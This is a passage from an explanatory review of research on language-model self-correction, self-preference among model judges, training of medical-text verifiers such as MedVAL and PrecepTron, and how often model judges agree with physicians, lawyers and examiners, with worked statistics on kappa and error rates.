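Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The correlation between whether a judge's own answer was right and whether its verdict was right rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. A stronger correlation means that a judge's verdict is more likely to be right when its own answer is right, and wrong when its own answer is wrong. It doesn't mean that the verdicts are more accurate overall.

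Suppose 60 of 100 candidate answers are correct, and a judge accepts only those that match its own answer. If the judge answers 40 of the questions correctly, its verdicts on those 40 are correct. On the other 60 questions, it wrongly rejects 36 correct candidates. Of the 24 wrong candidates, it might reject 16 that contain a different mistake from its own and accept 8 that share its mistake. That makes 56 correct verdicts, fewer than the 60 it would get by accepting everything. A judge that answered 80 questions correctly would get about 85 verdicts right.

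Similarly, in the experiment, a judge gave better verdicts on the exam questions when it used its own answer as a reference, but only if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between subjects.

### From failed self-correction to reasoning models

Early results on self-correction were poor. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. Some of the gains others had reported came from experiments that gave the model information about the correct answer, which it would not have in real use.

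Newer models do better, but they also change many right answers to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues tested self-correction on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, and all five models improved at least slightly. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. It corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions but replaced a right one with a wrong one on 9.3%, so it lost more than a quarter of the answers it originally had right.

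The medical results are similar. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, self-review raised both models' scores on American licensing questions by about 1 percentage point but lowered them by about 2 on questions about research abstracts. GPT-4o approved more than 85% of its first answers immediately on every test. Since 29% of its first answers about the abstracts were wrong, it must have approved at least 48% of those wrong answers.

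A vague challenge works no better than a detailed review. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, researchers asked four chatbots "Are you sure?" after each of 376 questions. The chatbots changed 4–8% of their answers, and no chatbot's overall score changed by more than about half a percentage point. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* reports a larger effect on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers). When challenged in a test of medical social skills, it changed 12 of 40 answers, and its score fell from 90% to 78%. The question "Are you sure?" contains no medical information, so the model can respond only to the suggestion of doubt.

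Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, tested a narrower check. Four models from 2025 listed diagnoses for 106 written psychiatric cases. Two were reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro), and the other two ran without extended reasoning. The researchers then showed each model pairs of its own diagnoses and asked whether both were necessary or one explained the other better. This check could remove diagnoses but not add any.

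| Model | First diagnoses that were right | Wrong diagnoses deleted | Right diagnoses deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 54 of 133 | 3 of 124 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 36 of 108 | 5 of 125 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 19 of 86 | 6 of 127 |
| o3-pro | 74% | 8 of 48 | 9 of 135 |

Across the four models, the check significantly increased the share of listed diagnoses that were correct, but it helped less when a model's first list was better. It removed 41% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong diagnoses but only 17% of o3-pro's, and it deleted more correct diagnoses than wrong ones from o3-pro's lists. The published instruction for the check has no space for the case description, so the models may have judged the pairs without seeing the patient's history again. Including the history might improve the check.

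Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why strong models gain little from a second check. Reasoning models often check their work while writing the answer, so the same model has fewer mistakes left to find afterwards. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to correct.

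Self-review can also be too strict. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Different models, including Gemini itself, then reviewed the same solutions, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the right ones. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b rejected 56% of the wrong ones and only 2% of the right ones. Final accuracy was 58% with self-review and 64% with gpt-oss-20b, but a difference of this size could easily be chance on 100 problems.

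Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's precision should matter more than how many errors it detects. That makes sense when the generator revises its answer. Gemini usually ignored its own false alarms, but the three right answers it did change all became wrong. The conclusion is less convincing if the software withholds rejected answers. Self-review would then release 41 answers, 7 of them wrong (17%), while review by gpt-oss-20b would release 72, 21 of them wrong (29%). However, self-review would also withhold 18 right answers, compared with one for gpt-oss-20b.

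### Self-preference

Models tend to favour their own work when they rank several answers, even though a model that rejects a third of its own right answers hardly seems biased in its own favour. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 real questions from American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which.

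A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so Ansari and colleagues measured bias by comparing different models' rankings of the same answer. They took the average place that the other seven models gave an answer and subtracted the place given by the model that wrote it. If the others put an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it put it third, the bias is 2 places. The bias averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight models. It persisted when the models judged without a rubric, and it shrank by only about 0.09 places when they could see which model had written each answer.

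This measure only compares models with one another, so it can't show whether an answer deserved its higher ranking. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with known answers, so that a model's preference for its own answer counts as legitimate when that answer is correct. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept any plausible wrong answer, not just its own, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also compares how the judge treats its own poor answers with how it treats equally poor answers from a model of similar ability.

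A model may approve its own wrong answer because it favours its own work or because it can't tell right answers from wrong ones on the subject. Using a different model of the same ability as the judge should help with the first problem, but will probably do no better on the second.

### A fresh context or another model

Starting a new session hides the conversation that produced the draft, which can bias the model toward defending it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites work by Tsui (2025) on a "self-correction blind spot", in which models are more likely to correct an error in text from an outside source than in their own. Adding the word "Wait" led models to make some of the corrections they had missed.

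The measured benefit of reviewing an answer in a new session is small. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of objections that were correct. A review in a new session scored 28.6% and one in the original session 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing twice in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%. A new session also doesn't change what the model knows, so it won't correct a dose that the model has learned wrongly.

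There is stronger evidence for using a verifier from another model family, which has different knowledge and tendencies. Lu and colleagues measured how much a verifier raised the share of right answers if the generator kept producing answers until the verifier accepted one. The gain was largest when the two models came from different families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model checked itself. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Extra training in reasoning made models better at checking other families' work and worse at checking their own.

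Even a different model from the same company may be biased towards the answer it checks. In a test of creative writing, *CSWBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured texts by two other GPT models about as much as its own.

Different model families also tend to repeat different mistakes. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. A model from another family would therefore often disagree with a dose of 1,200 mg, but the disagreement alone wouldn't show which model was right.

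The second model must also be good enough at the task. In Jain's experiment, a stronger verifier from another family picked correct solutions 3.5 percentage points more often than the generator did by itself, and a weaker one did 2.3 points worse than the generator. Llama 3.1 8B, which scores drafts in the CareGuardAI health chatbot, solved almost none of Tanveer's mathematics problems. As a reviewer, it rejected 2 of the 48 wrong answers, and neither rejection changed the final answer.

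## How can a verifier be trained for medical text without expert labels?

A hospital that runs a verifier on its own computers keeps patient data on site and pays little for each check. But models small enough for this tend to judge medical text poorly without extra training, and having physicians grade texts for that training is expensive. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL, a method from Stanford University for training a verifier without physicians' grades. The paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. In MedVAL, one language model writes texts with deliberate errors, a second grades them, and the verifier learns from the grades.

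### Planting errors and grading them

MedVAL starts from a source, such as the findings section of a chest X-ray report, and needs two versions of a text based on it, such as a summary. One version should be clean. For the other, software picks one of four risk levels at random and instructs the generator to make the text that bad. Physicians helped define the levels:

| Level | Intended degradation (δ) | Risk | What should happen to the text |
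|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | No expert review needed |
| 2 | 0.33 | Low | Expert review optional |
| 3 | 0.67 | Moderate | Expert review required |
| 4 | 1 | High | Expert must rewrite it |

At level 4, for example, the generator must include errors that could lead to unsafe clinical decisions. If the dataset contains a version written by a professional, such as a radiologist's summary, that text serves as the clean version. The method needs no expert grades, but it still uses some expert writing.

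The grading model then compares each version with the source and assigns it a level. In the main experiments GPT-4o did both jobs, writing the texts and grading them. Its grades don't always match the intended levels, so Aali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which the two roughly agree. If *g* is the grade of the clean text and *h* the grade of the degraded one, both on the scale from 0 to 1, the consistency score is:

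consistency = 1 − [g² + (h − δ)² + (h − g − δ)²] / 6

The first term penalises a bad grade for the clean text. The second penalises a difference between the degraded text's grade and its intended level, and the third checks whether the gap between the two grades is as large as intended. The bracket can't exceed 6, which it reaches when δ is 1 and the grades are exactly the wrong way round, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Aali and colleagues keep pairs that score at least 0.9:

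| δ | Grade of clean text | Grade of degraded text | Consistency | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | No |

On a four-level scale, this threshold keeps a pair if neither grade is more than one level off, unless the grader rates the clean text one level too severely and the degraded text one level too leniently.

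Disagreements of one level can therefore remain in the training data. The most important is in the first row, where the generator was instructed to write a text that requires expert review and the grader rated it acceptable. The verifier then learns the grader's level instead of the intended one. The grader's level may be correct, since generators often insert a milder error than instructed. But the grader may also have underestimated a serious error, and the formula gives the same score in both cases.

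If GPT-4o misses a planted level 3 or 4 error altogether and grades the text level 1, the filter removes the pair. This keeps the worst mislabelled examples out of the training data, but it also means that the verifier is trained on few serious errors of the kinds GPT-4o can't detect.

Those gaps could be large. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested models that hadn't been trained for the task on 256 radiology reports in which two radiologists had planted errors. GPT-4.1, a close relative of GPT-4o, detected 72–85% of inappropriate recommendations, depending on the type of scan, but only 34–48% of physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. Every report contained an error, so these figures don't show how often the model would raise false alarms. If GPT-4o has similar gaps,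 a filter that relies on its grades will remove many impossible findings and keep most of the inappropriate recommendations.

The filter improves the training data overall. It kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples, and four models scored 1.6 to 9.5 percentage points higher on the four-level grading test when trained on these than when trained on all 2,000. Filtering also helped when a model wrote and graded its own training data. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, kept only 3% of the examples it wrote, but training on those raised its score from 12.8% to 22.1%.

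### What the verifiers learned

Twelve physicians graded the test set, which Aali and colleagues call MedVAL-Bench. It contains 840 texts from six tasks: answering questions about medication, condensing a patient's message into one question, summarising radiology findings, rewriting radiology reports for patients, translating hospital records into Spanish, and turning a conversation with a doctor into a note. The training data did not include the last three tasks, although it did include one similar to rewriting radiology reports for patients. The physicians saw each text and its source, but weren't told whether anyone had planted an error.

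Aali and colleagues tested ten models and trained five of them. They report F1, the combined measure that Song used for reviews, for classes of text such as the four risk levels. Averaged over the five trained models, F1 rose from 37% to 51% on the four levels, and from 66% to 83% on the simpler distinction between safe texts (levels 1 and 2) and unsafe ones (levels 3 and 4). About four-fifths of the second gain came from Llama 3.2 3B, which started at 15%. The average for the other four models rose from 79% to 83%.

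The small models improved most. Qwen3-4B, which Aali and colleagues released as MedVAL-4B, rose from 43% to 53% on the four levels, passing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had not received this training. GPT-4o also improved when trained on its own grades, from 54.5% to 58.7%, the best result in the study.

The paper also gives each model's sensitivity and specificity, with unsafe texts counted as the faulty ones:

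| Model | Published sensitivity, before and after training | Published specificity, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.086 → 0.919 | 0.960 → 0.560 | 47.4% → 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.670 → 0.788 | 0.651 → 0.786 | 66.2% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.858 → 0.839 | 0.643 → 0.752 | 76.2% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.784 → 0.848 | 0.807 → 0.831 | 79.4% → 84.0% |
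| GPT-4o | 0.835 → 0.792 | 0.861 → 0.906 | 84.6% → 84.3% |

If the results are taken at face value, Llama 3.2 3B missed nearly every unsafe text before training. After training, it caught most of them but also blocked 44% of the safe ones. GPT-4o became more lenient, missing about a fifth of the unsafe texts instead of a sixth.

However, the sensitivity and specificity columns are probably swapped. The physicians judged 44.4% of the texts unsafe, so accuracy should equal 0.444 × sensitivity + 0.556 × specificity. For the untrained Llama 3.2 3B, the published columns give 57.2%, but the published accuracy is 47.4%. Swapping the columns reproduces all ten accuracies in the table to within 0.1 percentage points.

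Swapping the columns reverses the conclusions. Llama 3.2 3B rejected almost everything before training, then became more permissive, and the share of unsafe texts it catches fell from 96% to 56%. GPT-4o became stricter. It catches 91% of unsafe texts, up from 86%, and approves 79% of safe ones, down from 84%. On this reading, a hospital that wanted a small model as a safety check would have reason to reject the trained Llama, whereas the published labels make it look like the most sensitive of the five models. The full two-by-two table that Abou Mrad and colleagues requested would have prevented the confusion.

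The published F1 scores also match the data only if they measure how well the models identify safe texts. A verifier that approved all 840 texts would score 71% on that measure, more than the five untrained models' average of 66%. Training raised that average to 83%, but when F1 is calculated for unsafe texts instead, the average rises only from about 71% to about 77%.

### As good as one physician?

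Aali and colleagues also report that GPT-4o was "statistically non-inferior to a single human expert". The comparison used 90 of the 840 texts, 15 from each task, which more than one physician had graded. The researchers treated the majority grade as correct. For each text they drew one physician's grade at random, then compared the F1 of these grades with GPT-4o's. They counted GPT-4o as non-inferior if its F1 was less than 5 percentage points behind, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

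This test is harder for the model because the randomly chosen physician helped form the majority, so that physician's grade is more likely to match it. Other features weaken the result. *MedVAL-Bench* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2026) lists only two physicians each for the medication answers and the notes, and two people who disagree don't form a majority. F1 also ignores how far off a grade is, so mistaking a dangerous text for a harmless one lowers the score no more than confusing levels 1 and 2. A model could match a physician's F1 and still approve more dangerous texts.

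Fifteen texts per task are also too few to show whether the model performs as well as physicians on each one. The physicians agreed closely with one another on most tasks but much less on the condensed patient messages, where the models also did badly. Aali and colleagues describe the result as evidence about this grading exercise, not as a general claim that the model equals an expert.

### Checking an answer without a source

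In five of the tasks, the verifier can compare the text with a document that contains the relevant facts. One text in the test set summarised an X-ray as "suggestive of pneumonia" although, according to the findings, nothing suggested pneumonia. Before training, GPT-4o rated this summary low-risk. After training, it rated the summary level 4, as the physician had, and identified the contradiction.

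For the medication questions, the only source is the question, which is about ten words long, so the verifier has to rely on prior knowledge of the drug. Even so, the trained GPT-4o had its highest four-level score on this task, 70%, up from 60% before training.

One published example suggests a reason for caution. A patient asks when skin redness starts with fluorouracil, a treatment for abnormal skin cells, and the generator answers that it typically starts within two to four days. The physician rated the answer level 3 because the reference did not support that timing. Untrained GPT-4o rated it level 1, while the trained version rated it level 3 and raised the same objection as the physician. But the reference was the patient's question, which can't support any answer, so this objection would also apply to a correct one.

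The trained model may therefore agree with physicians partly because it has learned to treat unsupported statements as errors. That rule is sensible for summaries, but for answers to questions it could lead the verifier to reject correct information and do little to help it identify false statements. Aali and colleagues acknowledge that the input may not be enough for checking such answers and suggest adding a reference answer where one exists.

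### From planted errors to natural ones

Aali and colleagues used the same four instructions to plant errors in the training and test texts, so a verifier could do well on the test by learning what GPT-4o's deliberate mistakes look like. Generators didn't always follow the instructions, so the test also contains some natural errors, but the published scores don't separate these from the planted ones.

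The results on new tasks are somewhat reassuring. Trained GPT-4o improved by 2 to 6 points on all three tasks left out of its training. The other models were less consistent, as GPT-4o mini got worse at checking Spanish translations and Qwen3-4B got worse at checking notes. These tasks still used the same instructions for planting errors as the training tasks. On MEDEC, a separate test of finding and correcting errors in clinical notes, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%.

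The test set also contains far more faulty texts than a working system should produce. If 5% of texts were unsafe, the trained GPT-4o's block precision would fall from about 78% to about 19%. This calculation takes the swapped columns as correct.

Planting errors in visit notes can be much easier than having experts label them. For *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro invent errors for notes on doctor-patient conversations. They swapped these errors into good notes, deleted some sentences, and trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model to score every sentence. The model also scores completeness, so that a short note with gaps doesn't get the top score by default. A note's overall score is the product of its step scores.

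On 80 conversations, the model picked the clean note over versions with planted errors 98.8% of the time. When choosing which of three machine-written notes physicians had preferred, it was right 56.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 33% for a random choice. Wang and colleagues prepared the faulty test notes in the same way as the faulty training notes, which contained almost five planted errors each. This may explain part of the gap, and physicians may also prefer one accurate note to another for its style. Still, a hospital that looked only at the first figure would greatly overestimate how well the model chooses among plausible notes that differ in small ways.

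*HalluPeer* (2026) tests whether a model trained on planted errors can detect natural ones, though outside medicine. The model learned from invented errors in reviews of scientific papers, then checked 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 genuine errors. It caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, roughly 250 false alarms, so only about one flag in 14 was right. Training on planted errors can evidently teach a model to recognise natural ones, at least in this small sample, but anyone checking its flags would have to read many sound reviews to find the real errors.

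*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a similar problem in detecting reports that name the wrong side of the body. A combination of fixed rules and GPT-4o did much worse on real clinical reports, where at most about 1.5% contained such an error, than on artificial test sets with balanced numbers of sound and faulty reports. *HAD* (2025) describes general-purpose error detectors trained on planted mistakes. It acknowledges that planted mistakes can't capture the full variety of natural ones, but says people keep using them because natural errors are costly to label and researchers can't control which kinds they get.

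### A panel of graders

MedVAL's reliance on a single teacher is avoidable. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter verifiers to decide whether a medical article supports a claim. GPT-4o mini wrote claims based on a million article abstracts, and search software found other articles on the same subjects. Three language models then voted on how strongly each article supported or contradicted the claim, using a five-point scale. This produced 1.5 million training examples.

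Three people with biomedical training graded 100 of these examples separately, then agreed on an answer for each. The model panel's label matched the agreed answer in 74 cases, while the annotators' first grades matched it in 54, 57 and 69. The best single model on the panel matched it in 73, so voting added almost nothing in this sample. All 100 examples had passed the panel's consensus check, so they were probably easier than average.

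Training raised the two models' accuracy on five sets of biomedical claims from about 51% to 73%, which matched GPT-5 and other much larger models. Jin and colleagues then ran one of the models on about 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines, where any errors were people's own mistakes. It marked about 5% of the cited articles as contradicting the guideline. Two annotators checked 100 of these cases and confirmed 32. In some of the others, the claim was badly worded or the abstract alone didn't contain enough information.

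Only about a third of the citations the verifier flags are wrong, which is tolerable in an audit, where an editor has time to review a short list. More than half of the 32 confirmed errors concerned whether a treatment works. For example, one guideline said that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks later, but the small trial it cited had found no lasting benefit.

### A few expert grades

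A medical verifier can also be trained with very few expert labels. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a grader called PrecepTron on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. PrecepTron is based on Qwen3-32B, which can run on a single large graphics processor inside a hospital.

PrecepTron scores diagnoses and treatment plans against an existing rubric. Training raised its agreement with physicians' scores on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, training increased the share of answers it scored within one point of the physicians on a five-point scale from 82% to 92%, which matched how often the physicians agreed with one another. On another set of cases, training on 93 scored answers to only two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%, but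 untrained Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable than training and reduced agreement on some tasks.

Most of the physicians' scores were high, so Buckley and colleagues repeated the rarer low-scoring answers during training to stop the model from giving high scores to everything. Without that step, accuracy on one task stayed about the same, but agreement beyond chance fell from 0.72 to 0.51. A verifier that checks answers before users see them would need the same precaution, because it has to find the few bad answers.

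Buckley and colleagues built PrecepTron to grade research results offline and didn't test it as a check on answers before users see them. It also reproduces the preferences of the physicians who supplied its scores, including their leniency. A hospital could adapt it to local standards by retraining it on a few dozen cases scored by its own specialists. MedVAL can't be adapted this directly because its grades come from GPT-4o.

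## How often do verifiers and professionals reach the same verdict?

Developers usually justify a verifier by showing that its verdicts match those of professionals. An early study of this kind, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), gave discouraging results. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each read 25 questions from their own field, with one answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5, and chose the better answer to each question. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

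When instructed to act as an expert in the field, the judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time. Without that instruction, both figures were 4 percentage points lower. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

The raters' written explanations suggest why the judge fell short. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and tended to prefer the more detailed answer, while the psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a client. Lay people who compared the same answers agreed with the judge 80% of the time. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train language models mostly on lay people's preferences. Those preferences are a poor basis for a verifier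 meant to catch problems that lay users miss.

### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Some of it arises by chance, since two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each approved as many answers as before but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

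Correcting for chance matters when tests offer different numbers of options. *Fund2Persona* (2026) tests AI financial advisers. Its 15 human raters, only five of whom worked in finance, agreed with the judges on 78.7% of choices between two answers but on just 52.7% of choices of the best answer from a larger set. Chance agreement was 50% in the first test and 20% in the second, so the judges covered 57% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement in the first and 41% in the second. This gap is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

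A study of legal answers shows the full calculation. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected questions about fire-safety rules that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. GPT-4o answered them, and GPT-4o also served as the judge, marking each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the agency's official reply. The researchers then compared its verdicts with human ones. Per 100 answers, the results were:

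| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge and the people agreed on 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3% of answers. Chance agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or about 55.3%, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. The two human raters agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

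In the table, the judge caught 97% of the wrong answers and passed 85% of the right ones. Agreement and kappa don't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. If the figures for wrong answers passed (0.9%) and right answers rejected (10.8%) were swapped, both measures would stay the same, but the judge would miss 28% of the wrong answers instead of 3%.

This becomes a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 answers are seriously wrong, and compare three verifiers, the last of which is the example from the first section:

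| Verifier | Faulty answers caught | Sound answers stopped | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Flags few answers | 20 | 20 | 95.0% | 0.42 |
| Flags many answers | 40 | 95 | 89.5% | 0.39 |

Kappa gives the verifier that approves everything a score of zero. But a hospital that chose by either agreement or kappa would pick the second verifier over the third, even though the second misses 30 serious errors and the third misses 10.

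Overall agreement can also be much higher than agreement on a particular criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, no better than the best single judge's 0.75. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.97 for failing to refer the user to help down to 0.34 for a criterion called "Embellishes".

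Many studies report correlation rather than agreement. Correlation measures whether the judge gives higher scores to the answers that experts score higher. Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading written legal answers, that correlation can be perfect even if every grade is three points too high. Such an error doesn't affect a ranking but could change who passes. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also matched the level of agreement between people, measured by kappa.

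### When the experts disagree

A verifier can't agree with every expert if the experts disagree with one another, so its agreement with experts should be compared with their agreement among themselves. In law, agreement among experts is often low. Nagl describes an exercise in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 German practice exams on an 18-point scale. The graders had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points, and the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average.

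*PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, compares verifiers and professionals fairly by having two experts and several judge models mark whether answers met each criterion on a written list. The experts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.60 with the two experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. On this task, the better judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

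Other comparisons favour the judge because they measure its agreement with the majority of experts, but measure the experts' agreement with one another. Suppose three experts and a judge each give the right verdict 80% of the time, independently. Any two of them will agree 68% of the time. But the majority of the three experts is right about 90% of the time, so the judge will agree with the majority about 74% of the time. The judge then appears to beat the experts, although it is only as accurate as each of them. Nagl finds this mismatch in a test of legal research, where judge models had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority of attorneys, while the attorneys had 0.64 with one another. The comparison of GPT-4o with physicians in MedVAL favoured the physicians, because each physician had helped to form the majority.

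*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports a median agreement of 83% between judge models and experts across 13 studies. The result can change greatly with how a study defines agreement with experts. In one study, the same verdicts from a judge model matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%.

Some published figures measure how well professionals agree with one another, not with the judge. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a Chinese financial benchmark, three finance professionals reviewed the judges' work. The paper cites kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 as evidence that the judges are reliable, but those values measure agreement among the three professionals and would also be high if all three thought a judge was wrong.

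### Law examinations in Poland and Thailand

The widest gap between a model judge and professionals appeared in the grading of an exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write a legal judgment on the case from the 2025 exam. The official committee graded the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

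| Model that wrote the judgment | Total from committee | Total from GPT-4o | Legal provisions, committee | Legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 / 100 | 88 / 100 | 0 / 30 | 28 / 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 0 / 30 | 28 / 30 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 / 100 | 85 / 100 | 0 / 30 | 28 / 30 |

An examinee needs 50 points and no "cardinal errors" to pass. The committee failed all three texts, but a rule that released anything GPT-4o scored above 50 would have released them all. The two sets of grades were close only on style and language, where the committee gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 7 points out of 10 and GPT-4o gave them 8. The committee found citations of provisions that don't exist and a legal problem that GPT-4.1 had invented, although even its members initially thought the texts looked legally valid.

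Ordinary disagreement between examiners is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points. The most and least generous German graders differed by only about 36% of the scale on average. The criteria given to GPT-4o contained no rule about cardinal errors, which may account for some of the inflated totals. But they did cover the use of legal provisions, where GPT-4o disagreed most with the committee. The test was very small, with only three texts and one judge.

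*AppellateGen* (2026) reports better results for a model that judges appeal decisions. Four legal experts checked its judgments on 50 cases. Kappa was 0.45 for outcome category, and correlations on other qualities ranged from 0.45 for factual consistency to 0.77 for verdict consistency. These correlations don't rule out inflated scores like those in Poland. Factual consistency, which had the lowest correlation, is important when checking answers before release.

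*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judges with individual examiners in Thailand. Three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 bar-exam answers. Each grader had the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the examinee's text. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two raters.

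The examiners and a panel of three leading models each had an alpha of 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions. On the five answers to the remaining question, the models' alpha was 0.68, while the examiners' was −0.34, which means they agreed less than expected by chance. Three of these five answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code, an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. The grading rules don't specify how serious this omission is. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave the three answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two examiners gave them 6 to 8.

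The judges mostly agreed with the majority. Of the 26 judges, 22 gave these three answers an average score of at least 5, and none consistently agreed with the strict examiner. The three leading models mentioned the missing section every time they graded one of these answers, so they detected the omission but treated it as less serious than the strict examiner did.

An answer that omits a relevant section might be enough for a client who needs only the conclusion, but a lawyer who has to argue the point in court needs that section. A law firm that wants strict grading can't expect to get it by adding more judge models, since models of every size and price tended to be lenient. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that the usual method of choosing a judge, by its agreement with a panel of experts, favours the majority's view.

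Over all 15 answers, the three leading models had an alpha of 0.77 and the examiners had 0.36. The models' greater consistency comes almost entirely from the one disputed question, and it doesn't show that they were right. The examiners' figure is also very uncertain because there were so few answers (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.71).

### Official answers on fire safety

Chae and colleagues' judge did much better than the one in Poland, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. It tended to reject correct answers that gave more detail than the agency's brief official reply. Less often, it approved a general answer that lacked a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

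The human raters were two of the study's authors, who were not legal specialists. Chae and colleagues argue that the raters didn't need legal expertise because they had both the agency's reply and the relevant legal documents. The judge's printed instructions contain the question, the agency's reply and the answer, but not the documents. The 88.3% agreement therefore mainly shows how well a model can compare an answer with the agency's reply, and gives little evidence of whether the model could have found the mistakes without that reply.

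### Pharmacists and a question about acne treatment

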